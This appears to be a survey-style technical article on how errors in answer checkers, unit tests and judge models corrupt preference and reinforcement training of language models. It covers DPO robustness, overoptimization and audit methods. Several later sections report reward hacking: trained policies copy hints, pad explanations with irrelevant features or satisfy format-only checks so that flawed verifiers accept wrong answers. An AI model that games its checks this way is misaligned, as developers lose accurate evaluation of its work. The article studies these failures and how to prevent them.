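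One of the team then examined 40 of the 127 disagreements without seeing either verdict. Six responses ended too early to judge. Of the other 34, 18 were correct answers that the checker could not parse or match, and six had a defective reference answer. In the remaining ten, the judge was wrong. The reason that the checker gave for rejecting a response predicted which grader had made the mistake:

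| Reason for rejection | Disagreements | Cases settled | Checker or reference at fault | Judge at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not parse the answer | 75 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| No boxed answer | 35 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Not equal to the reference | 17 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In all eight judge errors in the second row, the judge credited a response that stopped in the middle of its reasoning. After weighting each row by its number of disagreements, Wang and colleagues attribute 68% of the disagreements to the checker or the reference, which amounts to 10.5% of everything the checker rejected. The estimate is based on 34 cases and misses any correct answer that both graders rejected. The problem also depends on the form of the answers, as competition problems with integer answers produced only two disagreements in 299 responses.

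Logging all these rejections as "wrong answer" loses useful information, because parse failures need a second check before anyone uses them as rejected responses, while responses without a final answer are much safer to use.

The harm from an unparsed answer depends on how else the response differs from the chosen one. Suppose a solution to the divisor problem ends in "twenty-four" and the checker parses only digits. If the solution is otherwise similar to the accepted one, pairing them teaches the policy to write digits, which is harmless and perhaps useful. But if the discarded solution counted the divisors in pairs and the accepted one used prime factors, DPO also discourages a valid method. If that method often leads to answers in an unusual form, many pairs will discourage it.

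Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. False rejections can also reduce accuracy. *TinyV* (2025) traces most false rejections in mathematics to natural language in the response or the reference answer, and uses a small model to recheck answers that the rules reject. According to the survey, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses in the *TinyV* audit were correct, and correcting such errors during online training raised the score from 51.8 to 54.5. Each training step took 6% longer.

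### Why more checks may not help

Adding a second check to the worked example can make the chosen responses much cleaner or slightly worse, assuming the new check has the same error rates as the first and its false rejections are independent of the first check's.

| | Good samples accepted | Bad samples accepted | Share of accepted samples that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 360 | 120 | 25% |
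| Two checks with independent false acceptances | 324 | 24 | 6.9% |
| Two checks with the same false acceptances | 324 | 120 | 27% |

In both two-check cases, the number of good samples in the discard pile rises from 40 to 76.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens between these extremes. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a check passes a particular bad sample. Some errors are easy to catch and others are convincing, so $\alpha$ varies from sample to sample. If a share $p$ of the samples is good and the checks never reject a good one, the share of good samples after $k$ checks is

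$$r_k=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]}.$$

If errors are independent, $\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]$ is the average $\alpha$ raised to the power $k$. When $\alpha$ varies, the expectation shrinks more slowly as $k$ grows, because the first check removes the obvious errors and leaves the convincing ones for later checks. With $p=0.5$ and an average $\alpha$ of 0.3, five independent checks would make 99.8% of the accepted samples good. If two checks' verdicts on the same bad sample have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 95.3%, so about 20 times as many of the accepted samples are bad. If a tenth of the bad samples pass every check, no number of checks can raise the figure above 91%.

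False rejections can reverse the benefit of adding checks. In one of Han's examples, each check passes 67% of good samples and 30% of bad ones on average, and both rates vary between samples. The share of good samples among those accepted peaks at 78.7% with five checks and falls to 62.3% with twenty. Han mainly treats a discarded good sample as lost, but a preference pipeline can also wrongly use it as a rejected response.

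These results come from theory and simulated data. The model treats the checks as interchangeable, which fits repeated calls to one judge, or an ensemble of similar judges, better than a cascade like CRAFT's, whose gates test different things. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that supports the concern for judge ensembles, in which nine leading judge models together supplied about as much information as two independent votes.

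A developer can measure the correlation by running a check twice on samples known to be bad. If $m_1$ is the share that one run accepts and $m_2$ the share that both accept, the correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{m_2-m_1^2}{m_1(1-m_1)}.$$

If $m_1=0.30$, independent errors would give $m_2=0.09$, while $m_2=0.153$ would mean the errors have a correlation of 0.3. The bad samples should come from the policy itself, because another model's errors may be easier or harder for the check to catch. If the correlation is high, a different kind of evidence, such as running the code, will help more than adding another similar judge.

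### Accepted errors persist over training rounds

Drawing new samples does not remove a verifier's blind spot, because the same verifier labels the new samples. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a loop in which a small student model answers questions and a verifier accepts or rejects each answer. A stronger model replaces the rejected answers, and the student trains on the replacements. The stronger model never replaces a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, so the student receives no direct correction for it.

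On GSM8K, gpt-4o-mini as the verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a student with 0.5 billion parameters but 55% of those from a student with 14 billion, probably because more capable models make subtler mistakes. In a training run with a 7-billion-parameter student, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate moved between 14% and 32%.

Training made the student worse in that run, so it is not evidence that errors survive otherwise successful training. That evidence comes from a simulated classification task, where the error in the delivered answers fell from 33% to 25% and then levelled off. With a perfect verifier, it fell to zero because the simulated teacher replaced every wrong answer with a correct one. When the student also trained on its own accepted answers, the error levelled off higher, at 30%. Preference training resembles this last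 version because it uses accepted answers, including wrong ones, as chosen responses.

Switching to a stronger verifier can exchange one kind of label error for another. On hard MATH problems, gpt-4.1 accepted only 5% of wrong answers, compared with 42% for gpt-4o-mini. But it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that about a fifth of the answers it rejected were correct.

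### A verifier that helps on one task and harms on another

Lin tested whether a verifier that produces useful pairs on one task also does so on another. Models that read both images and text answered each question four times, and a Gemini model scored each response without seeing the correct answer. Lin then used DPO to train each model on its highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with images, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 75.0% on the training questions and from 65.0% to 73.0% on new ones. On MMMU, which covers university subjects, accuracy rose by 3.5 points on the training questions, averaged over six combinations of model and verifier, but fell by 1.4 points on new questions. Testing only on the training questions would have missed this drop.

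Verifier errors explain only part of the MMMU result. Training on pairs ordered by true correctness raised accuracy on new questions by just 0.8 points, so the models carried over little of what they learned from the training questions. The verifier's mistakes account for the 2.2-point difference between that gain and the 1.4-point loss.

Those mistakes were common. In one combination, only 41% of the chosen answers were correct and 12% of the pairs were reversed. The pairing rule contributed because it always picks the highest-scoring answer, even when all four answers are wrong, as they were for 42% of the questions. A filter with a fixed minimum score could have skipped some of those questions.

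Lin fixed much of the problem by keeping only pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 0.9. The average change on new questions went from −1.4 to +1.0 points, with an improvement in all six combinations. When Lin kept 40% of the pairs, selecting them by the chosen answer's score raised the share of correct chosen answers from 52% to 87%, while selecting those with the widest score gaps between chosen and rejected answers lowered it to 47%. Methods such as *Ada-RS* that favour wide gaps may have the same problem, because a wide gap can simply mean that the rejected answer is terrible.

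The test set had only 200 questions, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the larger models had one reported run each. The direction of the updates is a second piece of evidence. For one combination, Lin compared the update from the verifier's pairs with the update from correctly ordered pairs on new questions. The cosine between them was −0.13, so the two updates were slightly opposed. After selection, the cosine was +0.22.

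### How much noise is tolerable?

Online training can cope with a fair amount of random noise. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on MBPP and inverted the test results for randomly chosen groups of samples. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 reached with clean results. At 30%, the loss was about 2 points. The confidence intervals are wide, and at 20% noise the interval runs from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain.

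Inverting a whole group reverses all its advantages, so if a fraction $p$ of groups is inverted, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the clean one. When 20% of groups are inverted, the average advantage keeps its sign and 60% of its size. Inverting individual samples changes their order within the group and did more damage. With 10% of samples inverted, the final score was 86.3, compared with 88.4 for clean training.

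These runs generated new noise each time a prompt came up, so later correct verdicts could offset an earlier wrong one. But a wrong label in an offline log stays wrong every time the trainer uses it. Plesner and colleagues did not test errors that recur in the same cases.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested consistent errors. Earlier work had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned well even when every reference answer was wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset and removed the 16.4% of "wrong" answers that matched a valid one. Training on the rest gave a MATH-500 score 9.0 points lower than training on clean data. The wrong references came from the model's own mistakes, so the reward reinforced errors the model already tended to make. The average drop in score across five benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong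 references to 9.8 points when all were wrong.

Both papers found small losses at low noise rates, although their titles seem to contradict each other. Their results differ mostly at high noise rates, and Gupta and Joshi attribute this difference to the kind of error. Random errors mainly slow learning, while consistent errors can train the policy toward the wrong behavior and can become more common during training if the policy learns to trigger them. False acceptances also tend to do more harm than false rejections. In one experiment in the survey, clean training scored 20.8. When the two error rates added up to 0.7, the score was 16.0 with mostly false rejections and 14.6 with mostly false acceptances.

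Plain DPO seems less tolerant of mislabeled pairs. When *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) swapped the two responses in a growing share of pairs, the win rate against a model trained on clean labels fell steadily from 50.0% to 34.5%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found DPO and SimPO the most sensitive of the losses it compared. Losses that correct for random flips help, but *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) found that the benefit of one such loss did not extend to flips aimed at particular pairs. A filter's mistakes also fall on particular kinds of response, though not through an attack.

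These experiments test the effect of reversed pairs, the rarest kind of wrong pair in the worked example. None of them tests pairs of two bad responses, the most common kind, so their tolerance limits cannot be used directly as an acceptable error rate for a filter.

### Training only on trusted verdicts

Some checks are much more reliable when they reject an answer than when they accept one. A program that fails a valid unit test is wrong, but a program that passes a few tests may also be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this with programs from Qwen3-4B. Of the programs that passed the public tests, 21% were wrong on one benchmark and 65% on another. When the model checked its own answers to olympiad problems, 96% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but so were 46% of the answers it accepted.

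The NOPO method trains only on rejected samples, using the NPO loss to lower their probability. Accepted samples affect only the weight of that loss. If $c$ of the $G$ samples for a prompt are accepted, NOPO multiplies the loss by $c/G$, so a prompt with no accepted samples contributes nothing, as in GRPO.

Averaged over five benchmarks, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts rose from 46.9% to 52.9% with NOPO and to 48.9% with GRPO. But with a single attempt on CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems, GRPO solved 37.2%, compared with 26.9% for NOPO and 25.0% for the base model. Making 16 attempts is only useful if there is a way to pick out a correct one, which is hard when the available check accepts many wrong answers.

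Xu and colleagues drew new samples throughout training, so their results do not show how well NOPO would work on an old filter log. The principle can still guide the choice of method. A strict answer checker has the opposite bias from a few unit tests, since its acceptances are reliable but many of its rejections are not. RFT on the accepted samples suits such a checker, and DPO becomes safer after a second check of the parse failures. The assumption that a program is wrong if it fails its tests also needs checking, particularly when a language model wrote the tests.

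### Auditing each stage

An audit should sample the accepted responses and the discards from each stage separately, and the reviewer should not see the filter's verdict.

| Stage | What to do | Sign of a faulty check |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Rerun failed programs in a clean environment with a longer time limit | The program now runs |
| Completeness | Review empty outputs against the request | An empty result was the correct one |
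| Parsing | Rewrite known correct answers in equivalent forms, and send real parse failures to a second parser or a judge | The checker rejects an equivalent answer |
| Reference answer | Have a strong model list every valid answer, then review the mismatches by hand | A discarded answer is valid |
| Unit tests | Run a known good solution, then run accepted programs on extra tests | The good solution fails, or accepted programs do |
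| Judge | Compare its verdicts with human labels, and include unfinished answers | The judge accepts an answer with no conclusion |

The parsing audit takes little work and can find large errors. In one test that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. Unit-test errors can be concentrated in a few test suites. In another study, repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false acceptances.

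A few hundred samples are enough for a rough estimate of the filter's error rate. If the true share of good samples among the discards is 7.7%, reviewing 200 of them gives a standard error of about 1.9 points. If a reviewer finds no errors in $n$ random samples, the error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, or 3% for 100 samples. The samples should come from the policy in training, and the developer should repeat the audit after training because the policy's errors change.

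Random audits are more useful for measuring a verifier's blind spot than for correcting it. In a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, checking a random 40% of answers and training on the corrections lowered the final error from 25% to only 22%, while using four verifiers with different blind spots lowered it to 14%. Reviewers can find more errors by starting with the pairs that seem most likely to be mislabeled. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates during training how likely each pair is to be reversed. With 20% of the labels flipped, its estimate ranked a flipped pair above an unflipped one about 73% of the time. This is not accurate enough to delete pairs automatically, but it can help reviewers decide which ones to check first.

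## Can a model exploit the filter without online training?

Both online and offline training can exploit a filter that makes mistakes. In online training, the policy keeps generating new outputs, and some may pass a check without doing the task. Training then makes such outputs more common in later batches. In offline training, the verifier does not check new outputs from the policy, but training can still amplify any feature that separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, such as length, format or traits common to responses rejected at one stage.

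CRAFT's completeness gate, which rejects empty outputs, could fail with both online and offline training. An online policy might pass the gate by replacing missing figures with zeros, and do so more often as training continues. An offline policy trained with empty outputs as the rejected responses might learn to write longer programs, whether or not they return the right figures.

### The implicit reward

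A DPO policy's implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y)$, is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. At $\beta=0.1$, a response that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model has an implicit reward of 0.23.

Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives back the policy itself:

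$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

A DPO policy is therefore always the best policy for its own implicit reward. If that reward overvalues long responses, the policy already writes them too often. In RLHF, by contrast, a flaw in the reward model does harm only if the policy reaches outputs that the flaw affects.

### Features that predict the label

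Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well an irrelevant feature predicts which response is the chosen one. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen responses with the feature and $p_r$ the share of rejected ones. A classifier that sees only this feature, and guesses when both responses or neither have it, picks the chosen response with probability

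$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

The proof assumes that the two responses are sampled independently, but the formula holds without this assumption. The share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, minus the share in which only the rejected one has it, always equals $p_c-p_r$. Collecting more pairs from the same source does not reduce this gap.

Curci and colleagues studied datasets in which a larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller one writes every rejected response, so each model's habits predict the label. Training on responses from many models, ranked by a judge, raised a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. When single pairs of models rewrote the responses, without a judge, the average change was −0.1 points. Adding more generating models, still without a judge, recovered part of the lost improvement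 for most of the models tested, so the lack of variety probably caused some of the drop. Data from a single pair can still work, as it did in Olmo 3's DPO stage.

A filter log usually avoids this problem because the same policy writes the chosen and rejected responses, but the filter can introduce other differences between them. Suppose 80% of incomplete outputs come from programs under 20 lines, compared with 30% of accepted programs and of all other discards. If every rejected response failed the completeness gate, length alone would identify the chosen response 75% of the time. If the rejected responses came from all three gates in CRAFT's proportions, that figure would fall to 56%. Mixing rejections from different gates therefore makes the differences introduced by any one gate less predictive.

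A developer should also check each type of prompt separately. If accepted mathematics answers use headings 40 percentage points more often than rejected ones, and accepted code answers use them 40 points less often, the overall gap can be zero. Within each type, whether an answer uses headings still predicts its label correctly 70% of the time.

Training on correct preference labels can make a policy worse if the policy cannot represent the true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, which raises the first response's implicit reward by as much as it lowers the second's. If most pairs compare the first response with the third, training favors the first response and makes the second, which is the best, less likely. If all three start equally likely, moving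 the first two logits by +1 and −1 lowers the expected reward from 1 to about 0.85. The drop results from how often each pair is compared, so the mix of rejection stages in a filter log could have the same effect.

One remedy is to train on ties, which are pairs of answers of about equal quality. Ties teach the policy to ignore the ways the two answers differ. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) picks the ties that most reduce reliance on irrelevant features, so a limited number is enough. Two accepted answers to the same prompt could serve as a tie if both are actually correct.

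### Overoptimization in offline methods

Overoptimization occurs when further training against an imperfect objective lowers true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for online training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a synthetic setup. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people to label training data for a second, imperfect reward model, then tracked the gold score while optimizing against the imperfect one.

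Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, made the first systematic measurement of overoptimization with offline losses. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. This setting has no external reward to exploit, so the researchers plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the reference model.

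For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further away. In the runs with weak KL constraints, it usually peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly declined at all. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for online training also fitted these win rates:

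$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

It peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a peak more than this particular formula.

Training statistics did not reveal the decline. For DPO, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs closely tracked the win rate. A developer therefore needs to evaluate new outputs from saved versions of the model to know when to stop training.

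Length was one of the features the policies amplified. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained the most variation in implicit reward on the policies' own samples when models were small or KL constraints were tight. Adding a length penalty did not prevent overoptimization. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which DPO's implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on data like its training pairs, but substantially on the trained policy's samples. A length penalty made outputs shorter, but length still explained 19–37% of the variance in 11 of 12 settings.

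A falling win rate does not by itself show that a policy exploited a shortcut, because ordinary overfitting or a shift of probability to unseen responses would produce the same curve. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. The main experiments used general preference labels, so quality may peak at a different point for pairs labeled by a verifier.

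### Importance weighting

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) traces over-optimization to the way DPO limits drift from the reference model. Near the start of training, the DPO loss contains a squared term that acts like a KL penalty but only covers responses in the data. When those responses come from the current policy, the term's gradient points in the same direction as the true KL penalty's gradient. With old responses, this stops being true as the policy moves away from the one that generated them.

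Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Pairs that the current policy would generate more often than the reference model count more, and pairs it would rarely generate count less. The average over old pairs then estimates the online DPO loss without new samples. The weight has to count as a constant in the gradient, because otherwise the policy could reduce the loss by making both responses improbable. Nguyen and colleagues also cap the weight, since a few huge values could dominate training. (Their printed formula takes a maximum where a cap needs a minimum.)

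The method assumes that the reference model wrote the responses and that the two models can produce the same texts. It cannot supply information about responses missing from the data. In the earlier example of two policies with the same loss, the pair's weight is 0.51 under policy A, which mostly gives the chosen response, and 0.006 under policy B, which mostly gives the unseen one. Training on the pair nearly stops under policy B, but nothing moves probability away from the unseen response. Nguyen and colleagues describe this effect as a form of early stopping.

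Long responses can trigger the filter too soon. If every token in two 200-token responses becomes 2% less probable, the pair's weight falls to about 0.0003.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on summarization. A gold reward model supplied the labels and scored the results. With a weak KL penalty, IS-DPO kept improving or held steady over two passes, while most of the other methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. On a chat dataset, IS-DPO won 74.0% of GPT-4's comparisons, against 71.1% for DPO. The results also depended on the evaluator. A DPO variant with a length penalty beat plain DPO according to a reward model but won only 58.0% of GPT-4's comparisons.

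### A guarantee from several policies

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the reference model generated the data. Its method, PEPO, splits the pairs into $L$ separate subsets and trains a policy on each with a slightly more cautious DPO loss. To answer a prompt, PEPO adjusts the policies' probabilities to a common scale, takes the lowest one for each response, and rescales the results to add up to one.

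A simplified example leaves out the adjustment:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Policy 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Policy 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Lowest | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Combined | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

Only policy 1 favors the first response, perhaps because of an accident in its data, so the combined policy rarely gives it.

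The guarantee depends on how well the data cover one good policy $\pi^*$, instead of every possible policy as for DPO. The measure is

$$C^*=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

If $\pi^*$ always gives a response that makes up a tenth of the data, $C^*$ is 10. With $N$ pairs, the shortfall from $\pi^*$ shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C^*/N}$.

The proof assumes a finite table of prompts and responses, Bradley–Terry labels and a true reward of limited size. Its bound is proportional to the number of possible responses, so it is far too large to be informative for real text. The "true reward" in the proof is whatever reward produced the labels. If a filter consistently accepts the same kind of wrong answer, every subset contains that error and the policies share it. PEPO therefore guards against errors caused by limited data, but not against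 a systematic flaw in the filter.

In chat experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes over the data and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and then stayed level when $L$ was large enough. At its best points, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons when starting from a Llama model and 87.2% when starting from a Mistral model. The better of two other methods designed to resist overoptimization won 70.7% and 82.8% at its best points. However, PEPO needs all $L$ policies to generate each answer and does not produce a single model that another training stage could build on.

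### Selecting samples and training with one weak verifier

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, weakened an exact answer checker by flipping some of its verdicts at random or by making it check only the answer's format. Hou used the same weakened checker both to pick one of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model's 32 answers to each GSM8K question and to supply the reward for 80 steps of GRPO.

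| Verifier | Accuracy after selection | Gain kept | Accuracy after GRPO | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | – | 18.3% | – |
| Exact | 77.2% | 100% | 44.4% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% | 42.1%, 45.9% | 91%, 106% |
| Format only | 21.3% | under 1% | 26.0%, 22.5% | 30%, 16% |

Paired figures are from two training runs with different random seeds. The two jobs used different sets of questions, so only the "gain kept" columns are comparable.

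Selection depends on a single choice per question, so one wrongly accepted answer can replace a correct one, whereas training averages over many verdicts, so random errors partly cancel. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, which differs from that of the clean ones. Its normalization therefore doesn't exactly remove the average effect of random flips, although Hou also argues that it does. At a pass rate of 20.9%, with large groups, 10% flips would reduce the expected difference in advantage between correct and incorrect answers to about 74% of its clean value. The Adam optimizer, which rescales updates, can make up for much of that reduction.

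Offline preference learning involves both selection and averaging. Building a pair means selecting an accepted answer and a discarded one, so a wrong verdict can put a bad answer on the chosen side. DPO then averages over many pairs, as GRPO averages over many samples. Suppose every prompt has a 20.9% pass rate and 10% of verdicts are wrong. The share of correctly ordered pairs would then exceed the share of reversed pairs by 68 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect checker. At a 5% pass rate, the gap would be only 32 points.

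These figures apply to the first update. Figures for later updates depend on whether the policy memorizes the wrong pairs, because an offline log repeats the same errors, while Hou's online runs produced new errors. Hou did not train on offline pairs, so the experiment does not show that DPO tolerates 10% errors as well as GRPO did.

Training with the format-only verifier is closer to exploitation because the verifier's errors are systematic. The policy followed the format in 97% of its answers but gained less than a third as much accuracy as with the exact checker. Hou's first validation code reused the training reward, so it reported this format rate as accuracy.

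### When online exploitation grows

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a condition under which wrong answers make up a growing share of the answers a verifier accepts. The derivation assumes that the verifier is fixed and never rejects a correct answer, and that training on its reward is exact and continuous.

Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the changes in the weights that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. The share $q$ grows exactly when

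$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

The first term is positive when the features that distinguish correct answers from rejected ones are even stronger in the accepted errors. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, all else equal, so exploitation can lead to more exploitation.

A simplified policy shows why the rejected answers matter. Each answer has two features: whether it passes the check and whether it does the full work. Correct answers are (1, 1) and accepted errors are (1, 0).

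| Rejected answers | Left side of the condition | Share of accepted errors | First DPO update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the work: (0, 0) | $q-1$ | Shrinks | $(1,\,1-q)$ |
| Do the work but slip at the end: (0, 1) | $q$ | Grows | $(1,\,-q)$ |

The last column uses the same features for offline pairs, subtracting the rejected answer's values from the average values of the accepted answers. In the second row, the update discourages doing the work, because some accepted answers skip it and no rejected answer does. Near misses can therefore make the model more likely to take a shortcut, online or offline, if the verifier accepts that shortcut.

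The policy can improve even as $q$ grows, because the verifier may also be accepting more correct answers. Correctness falls only when the shift towards errors outweighs that gain. In a simulation, correctness rose when 10% of accepted answers were initially wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when 50% were.

Moya and colleagues then trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong hint that ended in the right two. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the team properly checked a quarter of the accepted answers and added a correction based on the results, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct. The team built the task to be exploited, and the starting model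 had already learned from its fine-tuning data to copy the hint, so the experiment measures how fast training amplifies an exploit but not how often a policy discovers one.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured the true reward exactly. Models with about 4 billion parameters explained why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request and cited the features behind the decision. There are 124,416 possible requests, each with ten features, so a program can work out which features matter. The team trained one model against the exact score and against several weakened versions of it. "Selection error" is how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, counting each tie as half an error.

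| Training reward | Selection error | True score after training (0.731 before) | Features cited, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| No important feature is missing | 0.132 | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Right decision, reasons ignored | 0.504 | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
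| Random errors in 15% of feature readings | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |

The second and third rewards do not penalize irrelevant features, so the policy cited more of them. Answer length stayed normal, so a length check would have missed this. The fourth reward had the highest selection error but did less harm, because nearly every answer soon received full marks and 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal. Using a judge model caused no measurable damage.

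Exploitation was therefore worst when the verifier overrated a behavior that the policy could easily increase, and when scores still varied enough to train on. The policy may also need some skill, since one weaker model showed almost no damage until further fine-tuning raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764. In a second implementation, the reward for sufficient features also did damage in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. This damage was smaller, at 0.02 to 0.10 points compared with 0.22 originally.

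Measuring selection error is also useful for offline training. If a verifier scores the worse of two responses higher, the resulting preference pair is reversed. A developer can estimate how often this happens on test responses of known quality before building any pairs.

A better verifier slows exploitation on open-ended tasks too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical questions, using a judge model to check answers against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that three stronger models unanimously rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. The kinds of mistake hardly changed during training, even as the weak judge made more of them.

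### Is offline training safer?

Offline training can directly reward a trick that fools the filter only if the trick appears in its fixed dataset. If one output in 100,000 uses such a trick, a log of 12,000 samples has an 11% chance of containing it at least once. An online run with a similar number of samples is not much more likely to find the trick at first. But if it does, GRPO can give a lone success its largest weight, and each later batch may contain more examples.

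This protection is weaker against exploits that are already common. The digit model already copied hints, the access-control models cited irrelevant features, and the weak judge kept making the same kinds of mistake. A log sampled from such policies would include these exploits among its accepted responses. Sampling the log after an online warm-up, as G2D does, could add any exploits learned during the warm-up.

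A developer can audit fixed data before training by comparing how often features appear in chosen and rejected responses, reviewing the chosen ones and removing known exploits. The audit needs a source of correct answers other than the filter's verdicts. Moya and colleagues prove that one cannot tell from the record of an online run which accepted answers are wrong, because the verifier would have produced the same record whether those answers were right or wrong. The same reasoning applies to an offline log. An audit can also miss problems that develop later, such as a dependence on length that is weak in the training pairs but strong in the policy's own outputs.

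Offline training cannot correct an exploit that emerges during the run, because the data contain no verdicts on it. Online training corrects the exploit only if the verifier rejects it. For example, new verdicts will discourage answers that grow long enough to fail a length check, but they will reinforce padding that the verifier accepts. With either method, the developer can sample answers from saved versions of the policy and test them with a more reliable check.

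Cautious offline training may not protect a policy that later trains online. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that DPO with a larger $\beta$, which should keep the policy closer to the reference model, led to more reward exploitation during later online training. The paper's measure of damage rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as $\beta$ increased. Three points fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so this trend is not statistically significant. The proposed cause, a loss of variety in the policy's outputs, is also doubtful because the three policies had almost identical entropy before the online stage.

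No published experiment appears to train the same starting model separately offline and online against the same flawed verifier and then measure true quality. The closest is *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), which compares Olmo 3 models after DPO and after reinforcement learning. But Olmo 3's reinforcement learning starts from the DPO model, so the comparison shows the effect of adding reinforcement learning after DPO and can't isolate what each method would do alone.

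The access-control task would suit a direct test because its true score is exact. One run would use DPO on pairs sampled once from the starting model and labeled by a verifier that ignores irrelevant features. The other would use GRPO with the same verifier and number of samples. Repeating both runs from a starting model that doesn't write heavily padded explanations would show whether offline training only amplifies exploits already in its data, while online training also produces new ones.
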